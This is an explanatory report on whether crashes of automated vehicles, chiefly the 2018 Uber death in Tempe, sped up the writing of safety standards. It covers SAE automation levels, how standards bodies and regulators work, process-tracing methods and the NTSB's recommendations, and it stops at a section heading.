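# Whether crashes of automated vehicles accelerated the writing of safety standards

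## Which crashes, which standards and who writes them?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. California began allowing tests of these vehicles on its roads in 2014. By September 2025, Waymo, a driverless taxi company, was making more than a million passenger trips a month in the state, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Over the same years, engineers, companies and governments have written a large body of standards, guidance and law on how to build, test and run automated vehicles.

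Commentators often credit three events with speeding up the writing of safety standards: the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018, the investigations of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, and the dragging of a pedestrian by a Cruise robotaxi in 2023. Checking this claim requires knowing what kind of system each standard covers, because a standard for one kind often doesn't apply to another. It also requires knowing each document's legal force, which ranges from nonbinding advice to law.

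### Who is driving at each level

The vocabulary comes from SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, which first issued its scheme of levels, J3016, in January 2014. A later revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides the "dynamic driving task" into two jobs: controlling the vehicle's steering and speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens on it. The level also depends on who takes over when something fails (the "fallback") and on the "operational design domain", which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system.

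| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Human, who must be ready | Limited |
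| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2 the human is driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals", as SAE (2022) puts it in a one-page chart for the public. From Level 3 upward the system does the whole driving task while engaged, and SAE uses the term automated driving system (ADS) only for these levels. A Level 3 system may still require a human to take over, and that person has to be ready, whereas a Level 4 system must operate without human help, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a stable stop, known as a minimal risk condition.

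A feature's SAE level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on how the person in the car behaves. Someone who stops watching the road in a Level 2 car is still the driver, though a negligent one. Similarly, a system being developed for Level 4 is still classed as Level 4, not Level 2, when an employee sits behind the wheel during tests.

That leaves three situations on the road. In a car with partial automation, a customer has to supervise a finished product. In a prototype with a test driver, a paid employee supervises an unfinished one, and the employer can select, train and watch that person. In a driverless robotaxi, nobody in the vehicle supervises anything, so safety depends on the system and any remote staff the company keeps. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found the same weakness in car owners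 and test drivers. Its summary of the cases, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, describes how both lapse into "automation complacency", in which their attention drifts because the machine performs well for long stretches. The remedies differ, however. A carmaker can build in a camera that checks the owner's gaze, while a test program can also put a second employee in the car or shorten the shifts.

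### The three cases

Each of the events falls in a different one of these situations.

On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV carrying Uber's prototype ADS struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The test driver had been looking down toward a cell phone, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

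The Tesla case is a series of crashes involving Autopilot, a Level 2 partial automation system. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. On March 23, 2018, another Tesla on Autopilot steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver also died. This death came five days after the one in Tempe, which makes it hard to trace a document from later that year to a single crash.

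On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors subsidiary Cruise, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

### From best practice to binding rule

In news coverage, "safety standard" can mean any of about seven things, which run roughly from weak to strong.

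Industry best practice, which a group of companies agrees on and publishes as advice, is the weakest kind of standard. Its main author in this field is the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry program that began in 2019 under an SAE affiliate and covers Level 4 and 5 vehicles. The companies shown in the AVSC's *Who We Are* include General Motors, Volkswagen, Daimler and Aurora. SAE Update's *Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium navigates the future* (2024) reports that every member has to agree before a text is published, and that the group had published 13 by March 2024. Even so, agreement comes faster than in most standards committees because the membership is small and consists of companies in the business. Nobody has to follow the advice, and each developer decides how to put it into practice.

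SAE publishes information reports, which collect reference material on a subject, and recommended practices, which go further by offering guidance on how to do the work. Both must meet the same formal approval requirements. Under SAE's *Technical Committee Guidelines* (1998), a draft should have the committee's unanimous approval. Failing that, it needs approval from at least 66 percent of the members who vote yes or no, and those votes must make up at least half of all responses. A supervising council then reviews the draft together with the written dissents. Committee members, who may include government employees, act as individuals and not as agents of their employers, although they are often engineers at companies the document will affect. SAE considers projects for which industry, government or the public has expressed a need, and its committees frequently generate their own. Crashes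 have no formal place in that procedure and can affect it only by changing what people say they need.

SAE (2015) issued J3018, on road-testing prototype ADSs, as an information report when, by its own account, no safety guidelines for such tests existed. It reissued the document as a recommended practice in December 2020. SAE (2020), in its published rationale for the new version of J3018, gives incorporating AVSC's best practice on test drivers as one reason for the reissue. Material that began as companies' advice to one another thus rose two levels in status in about a year.

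A consensus standard, in the stricter sense, comes from a body whose procedure gives votes to a wider range of interests. Three such bodies matter here:

- UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit that grew out of the product tester Underwriters Laboratories, publishes UL 4600. That standard calls on a developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Manufacturers, consumers, regulators and suppliers sit on its technical committees and decide by ballot, as UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles* explains; outsiders may comment but have no vote.
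- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies, so its votes go by country. A full international standard needs two-thirds of the participating members in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes against.
- IEEE, the electrical engineers' association, ballots a group of interested parties and requires 75 percent approval. The IEEE SA's *Driving Responsible Advancement of Automated Vehicles* describes its contribution, standard 2846, which sets out the minimum assumptions that a safety model should make about, for instance, pedestrians and other cars.

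All of these are voluntary, including SAE's J3016, which SAE says imposes no requirements. But a voluntary text can gain legal force when a government adopts it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle regulator, adopted SAE's levels in its 2016 policy. California went further. To get a permit to test without a driver, a company there must certify that its vehicle meets SAE's description of Level 4 or 5.

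Consumer rating organizations, such as Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, write their own test protocols, score cars and publish the scores. Manufacturers don't have to score well, but buyers read the results, so a carmaker that wants the top score will often redesign a feature to get it. Ratings influence manufacturers only through car buyers, so they matter for Tesla's Autopilot but hardly at all for a robotaxi fleet.

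Binding rules come from governments and carry penalties. The main federal rules are NHTSA's Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set minimum performance for all new vehicles. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule, and manufacturers then certify their own compliance. States follow similar steps. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took comments on its driverless regulations for 45 days, then reopened comments twice for shorter periods, in October and November 2017, after changing the text.

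UN vehicle regulations are also binding, but only in countries that apply them. Government delegates negotiate them in Geneva at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) and adopt them by vote. A country that applies a regulation makes it a condition of type approval, the official approval a model needs before anyone can sell it. The European Union and Japan use this system. The United States never joined the 1958 agreement behind it, so UN regulations have no legal effect on cars sold there, although a company that sells worldwide may well build to them.

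### Who holds which power in the United States

No single American agency both investigates crashes of automated vehicles and controls their use. The NTSB has the most thorough investigators but the least power. It determines the probable cause of an accident without assigning blame, and the law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It mainly produces recommendations, which its five-seat board decides on by majority vote in a public meeting. According to NTSB slides, the board may address a recommendation to any organization with authority over the problem, from a manufacturer or trade association to a foreign regulator. Recipients may decline, so a close match between a recommendation and a later document is useful evidence that the NTSB influenced the document, but not that it compelled the change.

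NHTSA can write safety standards for vehicles. It can also act against a safety defect, by ordering a recall if necessary, even where no standard covers the feature. Its power over defects has mattered more for automation, because writing a federal standard takes years and the agency can open a defect investigation within days of a crash.

States decide who may drive and what may operate on their roads, while NHTSA regulates the design and performance of vehicles, a division the agency set out in its 2017 guidance. Both state and federal regulators acted after a minor crash in California in October 2021, and neither needed a new standard to do so. A Pony.ai test vehicle had hit a center divider and a traffic sign. The California DMV pulled the company's permit. NHTSA looked into the software, which led to a recall of three vehicles that the company had already repaired.

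### Oversight in March 2018

When the Uber car crashed on Mill Avenue in Tempe, federal oversight of automated driving consisted of guidance. NHTSA's first policy, published in September 2016, outlined a process for developers to submit safety self-assessments, voluntarily at first, and left open the possibility of making them mandatory. A year later, *U.S. DOT Releases New Automated Driving Systems Guidance* (2017) announced its replacement, *A Vision for Safety 2.0*. The new guidance listed 12 safety elements, including fallback, cybersecurity and data recording, but gave little detail on how to achieve them and no way to judge whether a developer had. Developers did not have to submit an assessment, and NHTSA would not approve or reject the ones it received. The NTSB noted that as late as November 2019, NHTSA had no required safety standard for automated driving systems and had proposed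 no test procedure for them.

Arizona required very little of companies testing automated vehicles. An executive order of August 2015 let them test with or without a person in the vehicle, as long as someone could direct its movement from inside or elsewhere if necessary. A second order, dated March 1, 2018, required companies testing empty vehicles to state in writing that the vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could reach a minimal risk condition, and satisfied the rules on registration, licensing and insurance. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber did not have to file one because it kept an operator in the car.

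California had the most developed rules. Its legislature had authorized testing in 2012, and since 2014 companies had needed a permit to test with a driver. The DMV then spent years on regulations for vehicles with no driver at all and completed them in February 2018. Under these regulations a company had to

- tell local authorities in writing where and when it would test;
- keep a communication link between the vehicle and a remote operator;
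- give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle;
- report each year how often, and why, the automated mode had disengaged during tests.

A company needed a separate deployment permit before it could charge passengers. The state relied mostly on manufacturers' own certifications and left vehicle design to the federal government, which had no standards for autonomous technology, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. An earlier draft of the rules required companies to give the DMV the safety assessments they sent to NHTSA. The DMV dropped that requirement because NHTSA decided to keep the assessments voluntary, and it asked only for a copy of any assessment a company had already made public.

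A state law of October 2017 barred the DMV from approving applications until 30 days after it gave public notice of the rules, so they took effect on April 2, 2018, fifteen days after the death in Tempe. California had finished the rules the month before the crash, but a timeline that records only effective dates would make them look like a response to it.

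## How can one tell whether a crash sped up a standard?

Even if work on a standard began after a crash, the people who began it might have done so anyway, so dates alone can mislead. To judge whether the crash sped up the standard, one has to decide what the crash could have changed and then look for evidence that would be hard to explain if the crash had no effect.

### What a crash can change

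A crash has an opening effect if it leads people to start work on a standard. The evidence would be a proposal dated after the crash, no sign of an earlier draft or working group, and a statement from the proposers that the crash was their reason.

The crash could still have had a scope effect, meaning that it changed what the standard covers. To check, one can compare drafts from before and after the crash and see whether any new clause matches something that went wrong in it. The match has to be specific. For example, a clause forbidding a robotaxi to move off after a collision until it has checked for a person underneath would fit the Cruise case and very few others. But if a new clause tells test drivers to watch the road, it could have come from Tempe, from the 2016 Autopilot death in Williston, or from the common-sense expectation that bored drivers stop paying attention.

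An adoption effect occurs when a crash brings forward the publication of a standard or prompts a company or regulator to start using one. Signs include a committee finishing ahead of its pre-crash timetable, or a regulator adopting an existing standard and citing the crash. This effect is the hardest to establish because one must estimate when the standard would otherwise have appeared. A crash can also delay a standard if the committee waits for the investigators' findings. The NTSB did not determine the probable cause of the Tempe crash until November 2019, twenty months after it happened.

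The same questions apply to best practices and binding rules. They are usually easier to answer for binding rules, because agencies such as NHTSA publish their reasons with their proposals.

### How likely is a coincidence?

Suppose someone announces a new project on automated-vehicle safety 39 days after a crash. To judge whether the crash prompted the project, one needs to know how often a gap that short would arise by chance.

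Take an invented rate of four new projects a year, starting at random dates that have nothing to do with crashes. The average number of starts in any 39-day period is then 4 × 39/365, or about 0.43. For random events of this kind, the chance of seeing none is exp(−0.43), about 65 percent. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − exp(−4 × 39/365) ≈ 35 percent.

So a date picked at random would have about a 35 percent chance of a new project in the 39 days after it. It would have the same chance of one in the 39 days before it, which would not seem remarkable.

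The odds of a coincidence rise further when someone looks at several crashes. With three crashes spaced well apart, the chance that at least one is followed by a project start within 39 days is about 72 percent. The odds also rise if the field is growing. At eight projects a year, the chance for a single crash is 57 percent. People rarely choose the window in advance. Someone impressed by a gap of 39 days would probably have accepted six months, and at four projects a year a six-month window contains at least one start 86 percent of the time.

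### Weighing the evidence

Political scientists often have to explain a single event that they cannot rerun. One of their methods is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and analyzed in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. Collier sorts evidence by whether it is necessary and whether it is sufficient to establish an explanation.

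A "hoop test" is one that an explanation must pass to remain possible. An opening effect requires that work on the standard began after the crash, so an earlier start rules it out, while a later start only leaves it possible. A "smoking gun" is evidence that strongly supports an explanation but may well be missing even if the explanation is true. A committee document that gives the crash as the reason for the work would be one. "Straws in the wind" slightly strengthen or weaken an explanation, and "doubly decisive" evidence settles the matter whichever way it comes out. Evaluators rarely have evidence that good, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

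In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends treating these categories as matters of degree and using Bayesian tools, which update a belief according to how much likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under another. The table uses invented figures to apply this to a reader who starts out 50 percent confident that a crash led to a standard.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the crash led to the work | Chance of finding it if not | Confidence if found | Confidence if looked for and missing |
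|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members mention the crash in interviews (straw in the wind) | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Work began after the crash (hoop) | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| A committee document gives the crash as its reason (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
| Complete, candid minutes record the crash as the deciding reason (doubly decisive) | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

The smoking-gun result comes from multiplying even odds by 30/2, which gives odds of 15 to 1, or 94 percent. By the same arithmetic, even if an influential crash always produced a new project within 39 days, finding one would raise the reader's confidence only from 50 to 74 percent, because a new project would appear that soon 35 percent of the time anyway.

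A clause that matches a failure in the crash can be anywhere from weak to near-conclusive evidence that the crash influenced the standard, depending on how many other sources could have suggested the clause. The same evidence is also easy to count twice. Ten news stories linking a standard to a crash provide little more evidence than one if they all rely on the same press release.

### Why a committee might leave the crash out

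The table uses a 30 percent chance that a committee would name a crash that had influenced it. The true figure is unknown, but there are good reasons to think it is low.

Liability is probably the main reason a committee's papers would not mention a crash that influenced a standard. If committee members who work for developers write that a crash showed the need for a certain safeguard, a plaintiff's lawyer may quote them to argue that a company without that safeguard was negligent. The law keeps NTSB accident reports out of damages suits, but it gives committee papers no such protection. Members may also avoid mentioning a crash because the company involved has an employee on the committee or because the investigation is still open. And a standard has to apply to many designs for many years, so its drafters tend to describe a type of hazard rather than the case that brought it to mind.

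A document's failure to mention a crash is therefore weak evidence that the crash had no influence. In the table, it lowers confidence that the crash had an influence only from 50 to 42 percent. The omission should count for more if the committee had no reason to be discreet, for instance if the same document names other crashes.

Committees can also have a motive to mention a crash that changed nothing, since a famous accident is a good way to introduce a project that its sponsors had already been planning for a year. A mention in the formal rationale, or a dated record of a decision, is therefore better evidence than a mention in publicity.

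### Other explanations

Even strong evidence for a crash has to compete with other reasons why a standard might have appeared when it did.

As companies put more automated vehicles on the road, crashes become more frequent and demand for standards grows, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. Counting incidents does not solve this problem. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that a rise in reported incidents can reflect more danger per mile, more miles driven or more reporting. They could separate these causes for automated vehicles only because California requires companies to report both collisions and mileage.

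A standard that followed a crash may already have been under way, as California's regulations were, or it may have served companies' interests. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes how rules that differ from state to state raise costs for businesses, which gives them a reason to lobby for uniform ones. States also compete to attract companies and copy one another's laws. *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) combined statistical comparisons of pairs of states with interviews and found substantial evidence that states learned from each other, with help from intergovernmental organizations and industry. A state that passed a law after the Tempe crash might therefore have been following a neighboring state.

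Changes of government also matter, mainly for binding rules and official guidance. NHTSA replaced its 2016 policy in September 2017, after a new president had taken office and six months before the fatal crash in Tempe.

These explanations do not always rule out the crash as a cause. Collier's addendum draws on work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who shows that rival explanations can both be true or form parts of a larger one. A committee might have had a draft ready for commercial reasons and then published it early because of a crash. The crash would then have had an adoption effect but no opening effect.

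### Focusing events

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of how issues get onto the agenda in Washington, sets out a well-known political science theory of how this happens. It describes three largely independent "streams". As Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes them, the problem stream is the recognition that something needs policymakers' attention, the policy stream is the development of possible solutions, and the politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens, and people who have been promoting a solution get a chance to have it adopted.

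Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that gives a neglected problem "a little push". According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, he found that transportation policy was more sensitive to crises than health policy, and that powerful symbols and policymakers' own experiences mostly reinforced existing concerns.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland argued in a later paper that an event gives advocates of a particular change the rhetorical means to make a stronger case. This implies that a disaster may not lead to change if nobody is advocating it. In the case of automated vehicles, there were advocates of change. *Incumbent-led transitions and civil society* (Hess, 2020) found that American consumer organizations were lobbying, publicizing research and commissioning opinion polls to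 slow the introduction of highly automated vehicles and speed up that of existing driver-assistance technology.

If Kingdon is right, a crash mainly affects the problem stream, and somebody else has to supply the solution. Scope and adoption effects should then be more common than opening effects, because a policy window may close before a committee starting from nothing can produce a draft.

### How often do disasters change rules?

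Research on regulation after disasters supports part of this account. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists conditions that separate significant reform from cosmetic reform. One is that the government had already invested in reforms that somebody had blocked. Others include severe harm with recognizable villains and victims, a persuasive story about what went wrong, and a series of crises instead of a single one. The paper also notes that the process often takes a decade or more, which makes a crash's effects hard to identify. A search limited to the months after a crash will miss slow effects, but over ten years a new standard will almost certainly appear whether or not the crash mattered.

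None of this shows how often a crisis leads to regulatory change. In *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) studied how rules change after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. They say that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically did follow, so their cases can't show how often it happens. As counterexamples, they cite Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, which perhaps produced no significant regulatory change, and the American acid rain program of 1990, which came without a preceding crisis.

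The best figures come from studies of natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years, using the countries' own ratings of their progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement. But neither the number of disasters nor their severity was generally associated with how much a country improved, and countries with more frequent and more severe disasters tended to improve slightly less. Someone who studied only the hard-hit countries would probably have seen many strengthen their policies afterward and credited the disasters.

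That result applies only loosely to cars. Floods have no manufacturer to blame, the study covered national governments rather than standards committees, and self-ratings may be too generous. An average near zero can hide large effects in particular places. Chile and Japan had disasters of similar relative impact, yet Chile reported a large improvement and Japan almost none. Still, the study is a good reason to start with modest confidence that any given crash changed a rule, probably below the 50 percent used in the table.

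Whether a rule improved is a separate question from whether a crash sped it up. *Oversight in Hindsight* (Coglianese and Carrigan, 2012) assessed American regulation after a series of disasters that included the financial crisis and the Gulf oil spill. The book containing that chapter urges legislators to think carefully before making quick changes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*. Coglianese argues elsewhere that government improves after a disaster only if people work out what failed and why. A clause aimed at the wrong cause can still be evidence that a crash influenced a standard.

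### Applying the theory to automated vehicles

Few researchers have applied these ideas to automated vehicles, and those who have say little about standards. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how the sociologist Jack Stilgoe studied the public response to the 2016 Autopilot death. Stilgoe examined what people learned from the crash and what they ignored, and called the process "haphazard social learning".

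The most direct application of the focusing-event idea is Tay's conference paper *Who's in the Driver's Seat?*, on the 2018 death in Tempe. It draws on documents, online discussions and 11 interviews from 2020 with officials, company staff and residents. Ten of the 11 interviewees ranked safety as the most important value for policy on automated vehicles, but Tay had no comparable data from before the crash and so could not tell whether it had made safety more important to them. The government officials tended to blame Uber, which had stopped testing in the area, and one contrasted its secretive culture with Waymo's. Officials who see a death as one company's failure have less reason to want a standard for the whole industry.

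## What did governments do after the 2018 Uber death in Tempe?

Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the death, and Pennsylvania published guidance on testing four months after it. In Congress, a bill on automated vehicles had been advancing before the crash but later failed. NHTSA asked for comments on a safety framework in late 2020 and proposed a voluntary program in January 2025. One way to judge whether the crash influenced any of these measures is to check how closely each one matches what went wrong that night.

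### The crash, second by second

The NTSB reconstructed the crash largely from data Uber's system recorded. The car's radar first detected the woman when she was roughly 350 feet away and the car was traveling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | The system's classification of the woman | Its prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
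| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency, but holds off braking |
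| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The software discarded an object's past positions each time it reclassified the object, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. When it kept a classification long enough to estimate movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would stay in that lane. It could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only after consistently tracking that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

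Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency the software suppressed braking for one second, to allow for false alarms and give the test driver time to take over. It didn't alert the driver when that second began, and the car covered about another 60 feet. After that second, the software was programmed to brake as hard as Uber's limit allowed only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

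The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference by changing the frequency of its own radars.

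### The test driver and the company

Uber was relying on the test driver to intervene when the software failed. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down toward it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

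Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording simpler and had the driver do both jobs, which let the company run more cars. A second person might have spotted the woman or told the driver to put the phone away.

Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones, and Uber fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of the driver in the Tempe crash. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management.

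The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system while she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, failing to oversee its drivers adequately and lacking measures against drivers' complacency about the automation, and it attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian, who crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation, which did not oversee testing sufficiently.

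### What the states did

Arizona's governor ordered the suspension of Uber's testing on March 26, 2018. That October, he created an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and help develop policy recommendations. But the crash did not lead the state to start writing new testing requirements, change what the existing ones covered, or adopt new ones. When the NTSB finished its investigation in November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona just as Uber had on the night of the crash.

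The strongest evidence that the crash had an effect comes from Pennsylvania, where Uber's automated-driving unit had its headquarters. The state had no guidance on testing automated vehicles at the time of the crash, and it published some in July 2018. Members of the task force that wrote the guidance told NTSB investigators that the crash and the way Uber had run its tests significantly influenced the text.

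The evidence supports an effect on the scope of Pennsylvania's testing requirements. The crash didn't start the work, since the state had set up the task force in June 2016, almost two years earlier. But the requirements match what happened in Tempe, where Uber had been testing at up to 45 mph with one person in the car. A developer that wants to test above 25 mph must either put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone driver enhanced training, and must have measures against fatigue and inattention. An effect on adoption is also plausible but harder to establish.

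Pennsylvania's guidance is voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state had applied for a permit under it by November 2019. All six were using two people per car, including Uber, which had resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The state asked each developer for more documents or explanation before granting approval.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing officials, published guidelines on testing in May 2018, two months after the crash. That is very little time to write a national document from scratch, so the crash probably didn't prompt the work either. There is also little sign that the crash changed what the guidelines covered. AAMVA advised states to name a lead agency and form a committee on automated vehicles, but it did not recommend that developers submit a safety plan for the committee to approve.

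By June 2019, 21 states still had no regulations on testing ADS vehicles.

### Did the crash stop a federal law?

Congress had started work on automated vehicle legislation well before the crash. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version, the AV START Act, in October. The Senate bill would have required manufacturers to submit safety evaluation reports to the Transportation Department on subjects such as cybersecurity and crashworthiness. It would also have ordered a review of federal vehicle standards that assume a human driver, as a step toward rewriting them. It would have let companies sell many more vehicles exempt from those standards, and limited states' power to set rules on how automated driving systems perform.

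The bill's sponsors, Republican John Thune and Democrat Gary Peters, hoped to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. In mid-March 2018, days before the crash, five Democrats, including Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Edward Markey, objected in a letter. They argued, among other things, that the bill would override state safety rules even if no federal rules ever replaced them.

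Both sides of the debate over the bill cited the crash. Blumenthal said it showed that the technology had a long way to go before it was safe for the people sharing the road with it. Markey wanted strong safety rules in place before companies sold the vehicles. Thune, who wanted the bill passed, argued that the death showed the need for laws written for self-driving vehicles.

Negotiations over the bill continued through 2018. Trial lawyers and several Democrats wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people into private arbitration. The sponsors could not settle that dispute, or the one over state powers, to everyone's satisfaction. A last attempt to attach the bill to year-end legislation failed in December, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

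The claim that the crash killed the bill is weak. Senators had put their main objection in writing before the woman died, and under unanimous consent one dissatisfied senator could block the bill. The crash may well have made them less willing to compromise, since lifting a hold is harder to explain after a death. If so, it had a reverse adoption effect by delaying a law that would have required work on standards. But the earlier disputes are enough to explain the outcome. In July 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) still included keeping the status quo and scaling back federal activity among the options for Congress.

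### Six recommendations

The NTSB adopted its report on November 19, 2019. At the meeting, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told Uber's competitors that they could build a safety management system, as Uber was now doing, and that "you do not have to have the crash first," Transport Topics reported.

The NTSB (2019) sent out six recommendations on December 11 and asked for replies within 90 days. The table shows their status as of April 2026, when the NTSB last updated *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. It also includes the closing dates the NTSB gives for two of them.

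| Number | Recipient | Request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require anyone testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate the self-assessments, including how companies monitor test drivers | Open, unacceptable response |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and driver inattention | Open, awaiting response |
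| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have a group of experts evaluate applications before the state grants a permit | Open, awaiting response |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to do what the board asked of Arizona | Closed December 15, 2020, acceptable action |
| H-19-52 | Uber | Finish setting up a safety management system | Closed April 26, 2024 |

All four of the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations to governments remain open more than six years later, and NHTSA still lists its two as open. The board closed the two it made to an association, AAMVA, and a company, Uber. AAMVA could satisfy the board by informing and encouraging its members, even if no state changed its rules. Uber had expected to need until 2024 to finish its safety management system, but it sold its self-driving unit to another developer before then.

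Federal law requires the Transportation Department to respond to NTSB recommendations in writing, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety* points out that many refusals are based on cost. A federal agency must weigh costs and benefits before issuing a safety regulation, but the NTSB does not have to do so before recommending one.

### The argument over self-assessments

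The NTSB objected to voluntary self-assessment first because few companies had filed one. Sixteen had done so by November 2019, while 62 held California permits to test with a driver in January of that year. Uber filed its first in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash. The reports also varied in quality, and some "read like marketing brochures", according to NTSB investigator Ensar Becic, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019). NHTSA's guidance only encouraged companies to "consider whether it is reasonable and appropriate" to monitor the driver's engagement, the issue that mattered in Tempe.

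NHTSA (2020) replied on March 6, 2020, a few days before the deadline. Its acting administrator, James Owens, wrote that the agency knew of no consensus among developers on how to judge such information from a safety perspective. Owens called the voluntary approach "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety, and said requiring reports would not be appropriate at that time. NHTSA would reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement. Owens asked the board to classify the reply as acceptable, but the board declined.

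NHTSA had a point about finished systems, since there was no agreed measure of how well an ADS must perceive the road, and the NTSB acknowledged that one would be hard to devise. But the NTSB was asking about tests, and an official could check for many of the failures in Tempe without such a measure. The official could ask how many people are in the car, whether anyone reviews the video of the drivers, and whether the company has turned off the factory-installed automatic braking and what it has put in its place. Pennsylvania was already asking questions like the first of these, and its requests to all six applicants for more information suggest that reviewing the answers was worthwhile.

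A 2017 crash in Las Vegas shows why an unchecked safety statement is not enough. The company running a driverless shuttle there had told NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be in a position to take control. After the shuttle had a minor crash on its first day of operation, investigators found that the attendant had no easy access to the manual controller. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) cited this crash and the one in Tempe to argue that NHTSA's description of careful engineering before road tests was "probably unrealistic". The board also criticized AV TEST, NHTSA's new program for collecting information about road tests. That program was also voluntary, and most submissions contained little technical or safety information.

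### From a request for comments to AV STEP

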